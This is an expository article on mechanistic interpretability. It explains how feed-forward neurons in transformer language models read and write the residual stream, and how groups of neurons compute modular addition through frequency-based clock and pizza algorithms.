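# How neurons and directions divide the work in the feed-forward layers of language models

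## What does a feed-forward neuron read and write?

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token position by a vector. To predict the next token, it passes these vectors through a stack of blocks, each containing two layers. The attention layer moves information between positions. The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. It projects the vector up to a larger set of hidden units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them, and projects the result back down. Many papers call this layer the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) reported much less success in understanding these layers than in understanding attention.

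A single feed-forward layer often has to produce several results from one input. For example, the Llama-3 models have one token for every integer from 0 to 999, as Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) note in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, so a model that completes 347 + 285 has to work out all three digits of 632 at one position. A layer might use separate neurons for each digit, which write to separate directions in the vector, or it might use the same neurons for all three digits and leave later layers to separate the results. Only experiments can show which happens, but the layer's equation limits both arrangements.

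### A layer is a sum over its neurons

At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and every attention and feed-forward layer adds its output to it. Elhage and colleagues treat the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but is the only way layers affect one another. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

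A neuron reads the residual stream by taking its dot product with a fixed vector. The result is a single number that is large when the stream points along that vector. The neuron writes by adding a multiple of another fixed vector to the stream.

The original feed-forward layer, which GPT-2 still has, computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,x).$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream after a normalisation step that rescales it, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, or GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The function acts on each coordinate separately. (Some models also add constant bias terms, which change nothing in the argument.) The up-projection $W_{\text{up}}$ has one row per neuron and the down-projection $W_{\text{down}}$ has one column per neuron, so the product multiplies out to

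$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_i a_i\,w_i,\qquad a_i=\sigma(r_i\cdot x).$$

The row $r_i$ is neuron $i$'s read vector, the column $w_i$ is its write vector, and the number $a_i$ is its activation. The function is exactly the same as before. Each neuron contributes its activation times its write vector, which is fixed, so the input affects only how much the neuron writes in that direction.

Most current open models use a gated version with a third matrix. Shazeer proposed it in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and its commonest form, SwiGLU, computes

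$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)=\sum_i \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i)\,u_i\,w_i,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)=z/(1+e^{-z})$, also known as Swish, is close to $z$ for large positive $z$ and close to zero for large negative $z$. The numbers $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the dot products of $x$ with the neuron's row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and its row of $W_{\text{up}}$. A gated neuron therefore has two read vectors and still only one write vector. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models with SwiGLU layers, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2. OLMo uses SwiGLU too, while Gemma puts GELU in place of SiLU, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) describe in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*.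 They also point out a symmetry: reversing the signs of a neuron's up-projection row and its write vector together leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. The sign of a write vector thus means nothing until one knows the sign of the activation that goes with it.

### Keys and values

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), an influential early account of what these layers do, also builds on the sum over neurons. It calls each read vector a key and each write vector a value. The terms come from neural memories, networks that compare an input with stored keys and return a weighted sum of the matching values. Formally, a feed-forward layer differs from a neural memory only in that the memory normalises its weights with a softmax, so that they sum to one.

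"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. Graduate students looked for recurring patterns in the 25 text prefixes that most strongly activated each of 160 randomly chosen keys, or read vectors. They found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. One key responded to text ending in "substitutes", another to passages about television shows. Multiplying each value, or write vector, by the model's output embeddings gave a ranking of next tokens. The paper compared the top-ranked token with the one that followed the corresponding key's strongest example. The two hardly ever agreed in the lower ten layers. From layer 11 the agreement rose to 3.5%, which is small but well above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

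The lookup-table picture fits the whole layer less well. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of the examples the layer's top token was not the top token of any single write vector. Because the sum can favor a token that none of its terms favors, anyone who searches for a "units-digit neuron" by reading write vectors one at a time could miss a digit that only a group of neurons produces together. Both *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and Naganna and colleagues still write the layer as a weighted sum of values.

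### Why a neuron is a natural unit and an output coordinate is not

A vector of activations can be described in any rotated coordinate system, but the nonlinearity singles out the one in which each axis is a neuron. For example, if two neurons have inputs $(1,-1)$, ReLU turns these into $(1,0)$. If we instead rotate the inputs by 45 degrees to get $(\sqrt2,0)$, apply ReLU, which changes nothing, and rotate back, we get $(1,-1)$. Rotation and ReLU therefore do not commute, and rotating a network's hidden activations before the nonlinearity would generally change the function it computes. The hidden activations thus have a preferred basis, usually called a privileged basis.

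The layer's output has no preferred set of coordinates. After the down-projection, every operation that touches the residual stream is linear, apart from the normalisation. If we rotate the stream and apply the matching rotation to every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model behaves exactly as before. We therefore have no more reason to expect a meaning in coordinate 1,207 of the stream than in any other direction, and to find "the tens digit" in a layer's output we have to search for directions and subspaces.

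The architecture does not favour any coordinates of the residual stream, but trained models do favour some, though they do not seem to need them. In large models, a few coordinates take extreme values. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced this effect in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. After replacing the trained model's normalisation with one that treats all directions alike, they randomly rotated the whole model, and its loss barely changed. Models trained with built-in random rotations also performed as well as the baseline. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attribute the extreme values to the optimiser, Adam, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

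The difference between activations and outputs has a large practical effect. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units in Llama-3.1-8B that is enough for subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "the parents". They needed about a hundredth as many units when they picked neuron activations as when they picked coordinates of the layer outputs. They suggest that the privileged basis explains the gap, but the experiment did not test this.

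### What the gate adds

A plain ReLU neuron prefers one input direction, its read vector. A gated neuron is more complicated. When $g$ is large and positive, $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ is almost equal to $g$ (98% of it at $g=4$, 88% at $g=2$ and only 73% at $g=1$), and the activation is nearly a plain product:

$$a\approx g\,u=\frac{(g+u)^2-(g-u)^2}{4}.$$

The term $g+u$ is the dot product of the input with the sum of the two read vectors, and $g-u$ is its dot product with their difference. The neuron compares the squared lengths of the input along these two directions, so an input along the sum raises the activation and an input along the difference lowers it.

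For example, in two dimensions, let the gate read vector be $(1,0)$ and the up read vector be $(0,1)$, so that $g$ is the first coordinate of the input and $u$ is the second. The inputs in the table all have about the same length.

| Input | $g$ | $u$ | $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ | Activation | $g\,u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 3.93 | 15.71 | 16 |
| (4, −4) | 4 | −4 | 3.93 | −15.71 | −16 |
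| (−4, 4) | −4 | 4 | −0.07 | −0.29 | −16 |
| (−4, −4) | −4 | −4 | −0.07 | 0.29 | 16 |
| (5.66, 0) | 5.66 | 0 | 5.64 | 0 | 0 |

An input along the gate vector alone leaves the neuron's activation at exactly zero, however long the input is. The neuron activates strongly only when the input has a component along both read vectors. In the third and fourth rows, the product is no longer a good guide, because SiLU never falls below about −0.28 and a negative gate therefore shuts the neuron off almost completely. The neuron responds strongly to the other two directions, writing a large positive multiple of $w$ for inputs along $(1,1)$ and a large negative multiple for inputs along $(1,-1)$.

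Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, reach nearly the same result and call the two directions the neuron's effective encoders. Their formula for the negative one has the opposite sign, $W_{\text{up}}-W_{\text{gate}}$, which in the example is $(-1,1)$. The sign comes from the gradient of the activation, which the appendix derives as approximately $u\,W_{\text{gate}}+g\,W_{\text{up}}$. At the input $(4,-4)$ this equals $(-4,4)$. The gradient points in the direction that increases the activation fastest, which from −15.71 is back towards zero. The input that makes the activation strongly negative lies in the opposite direction, along $W_{\text{gate}}-W_{\text{up}}$. An input along the printed direction gives the third row of the table, −0.29. The sign doesn't affect comparisons of absolute cosines, but it matters for determining which inputs a neuron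 responds to.

The same appendix checks the two-direction picture against real neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, the large activations had a positive gate value, with positive and negative $u$ about equally common. Across 300 sampled neurons from three layers, the average gradient direction at high activation roughly matched the prediction. The picture depends on $g$ and $u$ being of similar size. Where $g$ is much larger than $|u|$, the gradient turns towards the up vector, and the neuron behaves more like a linear readout along the up vector that the gate switches on. Shabalin and Piotrowski also say that the two effective directions are nearly orthogonal because the gate and up vectors are. Another reason is that the sum and difference of two vectors are orthogonal exactly when the vectors have equal length.

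A gated neuron may act as two units. Its positive side can respond to one pattern and its negative side to an unrelated one, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count every neuron twice, once per sign. The two sides cannot write unrelated outputs, however, because they share one write vector and can only add or subtract it.

Gerstner and Schütze compared the read and write vectors of neurons in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, and found that many neurons write along a direction they also read. Some strengthen the direction they detect, and these dominate in the early and middle layers. Later layers tend towards neurons that weaken it. Other neurons write at right angles to everything they read, as one would expect of a neuron that derives something new, such as a digit of a sum from the two operands. But we can't tell from the weights alone whether a neuron derives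 something new, because its write vector can also partly resemble a read vector when the two concepts are related, as with a neuron they describe that detects Ireland and writes Dublin.

### Neurons that serve several purposes

A polysemantic neuron is one that activates for several unrelated things. The 3.6 patterns per key in the Wikipedia model suggested polysemanticity, although some of those patterns were surely related. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested for it by giving a language model ten text excerpts for each of two neurons, plus one further excerpt, and asking which neuron the last one belonged to. When the excerpts came from the top of each neuron's activation range, neurons scored about as well as the units of transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate the layer. When the excerpts came from the whole range, the neurons' scores dropped noticeably. How polysemantic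 a neuron appears therefore depends partly on which activations are sampled, since it can respond to one kind of thing at its strongest activations and to several at weaker ones.

In superposition, a network represents or computes more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting features share them. For example, three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can each stand for a feature. If only the first feature is present, its dot products with the three vectors are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0. Two dimensions can therefore represent three features without error when only one is present at a time. If the first two are present together, the values after ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features are read at half strength. Superposition therefore causes little error overall as long as the features seldom occur together.

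Superposition makes polysemantic neurons likely, but a layer with more than enough neurons for its features can also have them if those features don't line up with the neuron axes.

Some neurons' write vectors must overlap, because a model has more feed-forward neurons than its residual stream has dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 feed-forward layers, but its stream has 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 vectors can be mutually orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues estimated that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons of the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one.

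Sums are unusually hard to represent in superposition because the units, tens and hundreds digits all have values every time. In ordinary text, a feature for tornadoes and a feature for television schedules can share neurons more easily because they are rarely active together. This is some reason, though a weak one, to expect a layer to use separate neurons for each digit. It is weak because each digit takes one of ten values, so features such as "the units digit is 2" are each rarely active.

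### Four tests for a pathway

In a multi-output computation, one layer must compute several distinct results from the same input at one token position. Here, a pathway is a group of neurons that reads the information needed for one result and writes that result, largely independently of the other groups. Many papers would call this a circuit or subcircuit. The layer equation suggests four things to check, each a matter of degree.

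1. **Membership.** The groups share few neurons. For gated layers it seems best to count the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately, since they respond to different inputs.

2. **Write directions.** The write vectors of one group are nearly orthogonal to those of the others. The groups then add their results to different subspaces of the residual stream, and a later layer can read one without picking up the rest.

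3. **Selective dependence.** The activations in a group change only with the inputs that its result needs. In 347 + 285, the units digit needs only the 7 and the 5. The tens digit needs the 4 and the 8, and also the fact that 7 + 5 produces a carry. A tens pathway may therefore respond to the units digits, but only through the carry.

4. **Causal independence.** Swapping one group's activations for those from another prompt changes that group's result and no other. Suppose one takes the units group's activations from 341 + 283 = 624 and inserts them into the run on 347 + 285 = 632. If the groups are independent, the model should answer 634, which is the right answer to neither sum.

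Small overlaps between groups of neurons and small cosines between their vectors can arise by chance. Two groups of 50 neurons, drawn at random from 14,336, would share 0.17 neurons on average, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. Small overlaps and cosines therefore count as evidence only alongside a suitable comparison, such as one with other neurons that the model uses for the same task, or one showing that vectors within a group lie close together while vectors from different groups do not.

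The tests can also give conflicting results. Orthogonal write vectors let later layers keep two results separate, but a later neuron whose read vector has a component in both subspaces will mix them again. A group may track the units digit perfectly and have no effect on the answer, because nothing downstream reads it. The swap is the only one of the four tests that measures an effect on the answer, so it probably deserves the most weight, but it has to swap a single group. Naganna and colleagues copied the activations of a whole set of arithmetic neurons from a prompt that a Llama-3 model had solved into a differently worded version that it had failed, and repaired over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. This shows that the set as a whole affects the answer, but not how the set is divided among the digits.

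A neuron can fail the first test and still contribute usefully to two results. Suppose one direction in the residual stream carries the units digit, an orthogonal direction carries the tens digit, and a neuron's write vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$ in these two coordinates. With an activation of 5, the neuron adds 3 to the units coordinate and 4 to the tens coordinate. Both results receive the same activation, scaled differently, so this helps if both depend on the same fact about the input, or if other neurons cancel the part that is irrelevant to one of them. The carry in addition is a natural candidate. Because 7 + 5 exceeds 9, the units digit has to drop by ten and the tens digit has to rise by one, and a single neuron that detects the carry could write both corrections.

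## How can a layer compute one sum in parallel parts?

Besides giving each digit of a sum its own neurons, a layer could split the work of finding a single digit. Different groups of neurons can compute different remainders of the sum, such as the remainder after division by 5, and the model's output layer can then pick the answer that fits all the remainders. Small networks trained on modular addition do something close to this, and their size has let researchers trace the calculation almost neuron by neuron.

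### A constructed example: 8 + 6

The layer in this example is hypothetical. Each of its neurons is a gated neuron without the SiLU, so its activation is exactly the product $g\,u$. Earlier layers have placed both addends, 8 and 6, in the residual stream as points on circles. On the circle of period 5, the number $n$ is at an angle of $72n$ degrees, so numbers five apart share a point. The 8 is at 576°, equivalent to 216°, and the 6 is at 432°, equivalent to 72°. The residual stream holds the cosine and sine of each angle.

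The sum sits at 216° + 72° = 288°. The layer cannot add the angles directly, because it has only their sines and cosines, but two identities turn the addition into four products:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta,\qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

Four neurons each compute one product. Their write vectors point along two orthogonal directions in the stream, C for the cosine of the sum and S for the sine of the sum.

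| Neuron | Product | Activation | Writes along |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cos 216° × cos 72° | −0.809 × 0.309 = −0.250 | +C |
| 2 | sin 216° × sin 72° | −0.588 × 0.951 = −0.559 | −C |
| 3 | sin 216° × cos 72° | −0.588 × 0.309 = −0.182 | +S |
| 4 | cos 216° × sin 72° | −0.809 × 0.951 = −0.769 | +S |

The neurons write −0.250 + 0.559 = 0.309 along C and −0.182 − 0.769 = −0.951 along S. These are the cosine and sine of 288°, the position of every number that leaves remainder 4 when divided by 5.

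A fifth neuron handles period 2. Even numbers sit at 0° and odd numbers at 180°. The sine of both angles is zero, so one product of cosines is enough. For 8 and 6, it is 1 × 1 = 1. The neuron writes this product along a third orthogonal direction, where 1 means the sum is even and −1 means it is odd.

The output layer gives each candidate answer $n$ a score by taking the dot product of what the neurons wrote with $n$'s own position on the two circles. This works out to

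$$\text{score}(n)=\cos\frac{2\pi(14-n)}{5}+\cos\pi(14-n).$$

The score depends only on the last digit of $n$:

| Last digit of $n$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 5 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Period 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Score | 1.31 | −1.81 | 0.19 | −0.69 | **2** | −0.69 | 0.19 | −1.81 | 1.31 | 0 |

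The right answer, 14, scores 2, while 19 scores 0 and 13 scores about −0.69. The period-5 group can't distinguish a final 4 from a final 9, and the period-2 neuron can't distinguish 4 from the other even digits. Their combined score identifies the last digit, because no two digits have the same remainders when divided by 5 and by 2. It doesn't identify the tens digit, since 4, 14 and 24 all score 2, so a layer would need more groups with longer periods to compute the whole answer.

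This layer does well on the four tests for a pathway. The two groups share no neurons, write along orthogonal directions and each ignore part of the input. For example, the period-5 group responds identically to 8 and 3. They also pass the swap test. If we take the period-2 activation from 8 + 7, which is −1 because 15 is odd, and insert it into the run on 8 + 6, numbers ending in 9 score highest, even though neither sum ends in 9. But each group controls a remainder, not a digit. Someone looking for "the units-digit neurons" would find that swapping either group changes the units digit, and might wrongly conclude that all five neurons do the same job.

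A single SwiGLU neuron is not purely multiplicative, because a negative gate value shuts it off, but two together can form an exact product. Give the second neuron the same write vector as the first and reverse both of its read vectors. The pair then writes

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u+\mathrm{SiLU}(-g)(-u)=g\,u$$

times that vector, since $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)-\mathrm{SiLU}(-z)=z$. A SwiGLU layer could therefore carry out the whole example with ten neurons.

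### One frequency per neuron

In modular addition, the network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ and must output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by a fixed number $p$, called the modulus. With $p=59$, the answer to 40 + 30 is 11, and there are only 3,481 possible input pairs, so researchers can test a network on all of them. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered small transformers trained on this task and found that the models place the inputs on circles and combine them with trigonometric identities. Their analysis described the feed-forward layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons turned one into the other.

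Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) filled this gap in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. They trained a one-block transformer with 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 59 until it answered every question correctly. They fixed the attention to give the two inputs equal weight, so the feed-forward layer did all the nonlinear computation that mattered.

A neuron's response to a number is a list of 59 values, and a Fourier transform splits such a list into cosine waves. A wave of frequency $k$ completes $k$ cycles as the number runs from 0 to 59, so its period is $59/k$. The model relied on four frequencies, 12, 18, 21 and 22, with periods of about 4.9, 3.3, 2.8 and 2.7. For most neurons, one frequency accounted for more than 96% of the variance in the pre-activation, the value that enters the ReLU. One frequency also accounted for more than 98% of the variance in the output weights, which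 determine how the neuron raises or lowers the score of each of the 59 answers. A neuron's input and output frequencies almost always matched, so Yip and colleagues could sort the neurons into four groups by frequency.

These groups resemble the ones in the constructed example, except that a single group could in principle pick out the right answer alone, because 59 is prime and so no two answers share a position at any of the four frequencies. The margin would be tiny, though. At frequency 12, the right answer scores 1, and the answers five above and five below it score 0.994. If the four frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 4 in total and no other answer scores above 1.9. The groups are thus partly redundant, but their sum separates the right answer from the others more clearly than any single group does.

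The groups pass the second test for a pathway, orthogonal write directions, almost automatically. Two cosine waves of different frequencies are orthogonal over the 59 answers, whatever their phases, so groups that use only their own frequency cannot interfere with each other's part of the answer scores.

Yip and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, for 151 models in all. They compared each neuron's input and output frequencies, leaving out neurons dominated by a constant term. The two frequencies matched for every neuron in 100 of the models, and differed for fewer than ten neurons per model in another 27. In the remaining 24, they differed for more neurons. This training therefore usually, but not always, divides the neurons cleanly by frequency.

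### How a group of ReLU neurons doubles an angle

A ReLU neuron has no gate and cannot multiply, so these networks need another way to add angles. With equal attention to both inputs, the feed-forward layer receives the average of their two points on the circle:

$$\frac{\cos ka+\cos kb}{2}=\cos\frac{k(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\frac{k(a+b)}{2},$$

with the same pattern for the sines. (Here $k$ stands for the frequency times $2\pi/p$.) The average lies halfway between the two points. In the example of 8 + 6, the points at 216° and 72° average to a point at 144°, and the angle of the sum is 288°. The layer therefore has to double an angle.

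The neurons do this through their phases. A neuron's input phase $\phi$ is the angle at which it responds most strongly, and its output phase $\psi$ is the angle it writes towards. In the model that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase ($R^2$ above 0.99 at frequency 12). The same relation held at every key frequency, with $R^2$ above 0.9, in 78 of the 100 models whose frequencies matched.

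A small example shows why doubling the phases doubles the angle. Suppose five ReLU neurons have input phases of 20°, 92°, 164°, 236° and 308°. An input at 144° activates only two of them: the neuron at 92°, with activation cos 52° = 0.62, and the neuron at 164°, with activation cos 20° = 0.94. Their outputs point to 184° and 328°, twice their input phases. The sum of these outputs points to 288.7°, a direction neither neuron writes in by itself and less than a degree from the correct 288°.

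The reason is that ReLU distorts a cosine wave. Cutting off the negative half adds a constant and a series of faster waves, the largest of which has twice the original frequency. The doubled output phases make the contributions from this wave add up across neurons, while the other components largely cancel. With infinitely many evenly spread neurons the result is exact:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}-\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc-2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos k(a+b-c).$$

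The right-hand side is largest when the candidate answer $c$ equals the sum. A real layer has finitely many neurons, so it computes a finite sum instead of an integral. Yip and colleagues interpret each frequency group as performing numerical integration, where each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, with a height set by the neuron's phase and a width set by the size of its weights.

The neurons' phases are unevenly spaced. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases averaged 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. The group's output still came within 3% to 5% of the integral for all four frequencies. Yip and colleagues also derived bounds on this error from the weights alone, without running the network on every input. The bounds were loose, at 48% to 70% of the integral's size, but any figure below 100% means that the explanation captures something real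 about the weights. Because the bounds cover all inputs, they support the explanation more strongly than a good-looking plot would.

The group of neurons is the unit that computes something, which matters for the search for pathways. One neuron gives only a single rectangle, which is a poor guide to the area. Removing a few neurons would probably make the answer slightly less accurate without removing any identifiable part of it.

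### Clock, pizza and cosets

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the averaging method the pizza algorithm to distinguish it from the clock algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described. The clock algorithm multiplies the sines and cosines of the two inputs, as the constructed example does. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's settings or starting weights could change which algorithm it learned from the same training data, and that one network could learn several solutions in parallel.

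The two algorithms differ in how strongly they respond to sums with the same answer. The pizza algorithm averages two points on a circle, which gives a shorter arrow the further apart they are, so its scores include the factor $\cos(k(a-b)/2)$. On the circle of period 5, the average has length 1 for 7 and 7, which share a point, and length 0.31 for 8 and 6. A pizza group would therefore add about three times as much to the score for 14 after 7 + 7 as after 8 + 6, while a clock group would add the same amount both times. When the two points lie opposite each other, a pizza group adds nothing to any score.

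This distinction is less sharp in practice. Yip and colleagues chose an architecture known to produce the pizza algorithm, yet the trained model's scores fitted the clock formula better, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86. They traced the discrepancy to a weak second wave in each neuron's input, usually at double the main frequency. This wave contributes most to the right answer when the main wave fades, so it compensates in the cases where the pizza algorithm fails. Across the other seeds, about 84% of neurons had such a second wave. Even in a neuron that looks 96% pure, the remaining few percent can therefore be useful. An analysis that kept only each neuron's main frequency would have assigned the model the wrong formula.

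McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clock and pizza are two versions of one algorithm. Their argument starts from cosets, which are sets of numbers that share a remainder. Among the numbers 0 to 5, the cosets for division by 3 are {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. A neuron of period 3 responds identically to all members of a coset. Several neurons with different periods together narrow the answer to the one number that lies in all the right cosets. The constructed example finds its final 4 this way.

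A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful cosets, but a neuron can respond to a set of numbers that is close to one. At frequency 12, moving five numbers along turns the angle by 60/59 of a full circle, so it ends about 6° from where it started. The neuron therefore responds almost identically to 20, 25 and 30. McCracken and colleagues call such an evenly stepped run of numbers an approximate coset. They prove that a first-layer neuron with a single-frequency response activates only on approximate cosets. The result is unsurprising given a single-frequency response, because a cosine is positive over one unbroken arc of its circle. The harder question, whether the neurons have single-frequency responses at all, is empirical. The paper tests this on networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, for both prime and composite moduli.

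The coset account also explains why a few frequencies are enough. Suppose that $m$ frequencies are drawn at random and equally weighted. McCracken and colleagues prove that the right answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, whenever

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1},$$

where $n$ is the modulus. For a modulus of 59, a probability of 90% and $\delta=0.1$, five frequencies suffice. For a modulus a thousand times larger, eleven do. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Most of the models of Yip and colleagues used three to five.

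The dispute over whether clock and pizza networks use one algorithm or two is mostly about how much detail to consider when comparing them. McCracken and colleagues accept that the two compute their features with quite different circuits, but claim that both follow the same overall plan, which is to take several frequencies, use each to rule out some answers, and add up the results. This shared plan matters more than the difference in circuits for how neurons divide the work. In both kinds of network, neurons form groups by frequency, and the groups process the same input in parallel.

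### Why a neuron settles on one frequency

A network could add correctly without single-frequency neurons. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) constructed weights that fit every example even though each neuron uses many frequencies. They then proved that such solutions are worse than single-frequency ones in a specific sense.

The margin on one question is the score of the right answer minus the score of the best wrong one. The margin of a network is its smallest margin over all questions, after rescaling the weights to a fixed total size. The theorem of Morwani and colleagues concerns a network with one hidden layer in which neuron $i$ adds $(u_i(a)+v_i(b))^2\,w_i(c)$ to the score of answer $c$. It assumes the following:

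- the modulus $p$ is a prime greater than 2;
- the activation function is the square, and there are no bias terms;
- the layer has at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, which is 232 for $p=59$;
- the margin is taken over all $p^2$ questions;
- the size of the weights is measured by the $L_{2,3}$ norm, which adds up the cubes of the neurons' individual weight norms and takes the cube root.

Every network with the largest possible margin then has two properties. Each neuron uses a single frequency $\zeta$,

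$$u(a)=\lambda\cos\!\Big(\theta_u+\frac{2\pi\zeta a}{p}\Big),\quad v(b)=\lambda\cos\!\Big(\theta_v+\frac{2\pi\zeta b}{p}\Big),\quad w(c)=\lambda\cos\!\Big(\theta_w+\frac{2\pi\zeta c}{p}\Big),$$

with $\theta_u+\theta_v=\theta_w$, and every frequency from 1 to $(p-1)/2$ appears in at least one neuron. If the two inputs share the same weights, their phases are equal and the output phase is twice the input phase, which is the relation that Yip and colleagues later measured in ReLU networks.

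The proof shows why each neuron uses a single frequency. Squaring $u(a)+v(b)$ produces the term $2u(a)v(b)$, so the layer multiplies its inputs, as the clock algorithm requires. A neuron's contribution to the average margin is then a sum over frequencies, where each term is the product of the amplitudes of $u$, $v$ and $w$ at that frequency. This sum is larger when the neuron concentrates its weight on one frequency. If it divides its squared weight evenly between two, each product is only 0.35 of the single-frequency value, and together they reach 0.71 of it.

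The network as a whole uses every frequency for a different reason. With all 29 frequencies of $p=59$ at equal weight, the right answer scores 29 and every wrong answer scores exactly −0.5, so no wrong answer stands out. Spreading the frequencies over separate neurons doesn't increase the $L_{2,3}$ norm needed for the same total output, because a neuron's output and its share of the norm both grow with the cube of its weights.

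The theorem's assumptions limit what it explains. It describes the best network under a particular way of measuring weights. It bears on training because the best solutions of the regularised training problem approach this margin as the regularisation shrinks to zero, but gradient descent might never reach those solutions. In experiments with a modulus of 71, Morwani and colleagues found that networks with squared activations and the matching regularisation ended up with almost perfectly single-frequency neurons. In ReLU networks with ordinary regularisation, the main frequency held about 90% of a typical neuron's power. The prediction that every frequency appears also fails for many realistic networks. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a second hidden layer or trainable embeddings sharply cut the number of frequencies.

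Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to sums of $k$ numbers, with an activation function that raises its input to the power $k$. Each neuron again uses a single frequency, but the width they prove sufficient is now $2^{2k-2}(p-1)$, which quadruples with each extra addend. They note that fewer neurons may be enough. If the number needed isn't much lower, adding numbers two at a time would take far fewer neurons than adding them all in one layer.

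Several 2026 papers study how networks change during training instead of how they end up. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) derives that, while the weights are still small, a neuron's input and output phases rotate towards each other until the output phase is twice the input phase. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes the same pattern for a more general form of modular addition. In its experiments, each neuron gradually loses all frequencies but one, and its output phase comes to equal the sum of its two input phases.

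*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) derives these patterns from the statistics of the training examples, although only for the dominant terms in a particular phase of training. For XOR, which compares two strings of bits, the same approach predicts patterns of +1 and −1 instead of cosine waves, and the trained weights matched this prediction. Periodic neurons thus reflect the task of adding on a circle and are not the default in feed-forward layers.

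*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with a single ReLU neuron, trained on the complete addition table without weight decay, need not settle on one frequency, so the task alone does not guarantee single-frequency neurons either. This is consistent with the margin theorem, which requires hundreds of neurons for moduli of this size. It suggests that neurons settle on single frequencies when they are trained alongside others that can represent the remaining frequencies.

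### Gated layers and multiplication

Nearly all of this evidence comes from layers without gates. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 and compared ordinary feed-forward layers with gated ones of the same total size. For each neuron, they treated the activation as a function of the sum and measured the share of its spectral power at the strongest frequency. The average was 0.34 in ordinary layers and 0.17 in gated ones, though both kinds of network reached nearly perfect accuracy. (These figures are not comparable with the 96% of Yip and colleagues, who measured the input to the ReLU, before it adds further waves.)

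The gated layers still contained the frequencies. Smithline and Mascioli looked for the directions in activation space along which the activations varied most. The strongest of these had 0.49 of its power at one frequency, compared with 0.41 in ordinary layers, and three directions held 96.5% of the variance. The gated layer therefore keeps its periodic structure in a few directions that each involve many neurons. In one network they analyzed, the gate and up-projection values were about equally concentrated, at 0.36 and 0.37, and the concentration fell to 0.22 only when the layer multiplied them.

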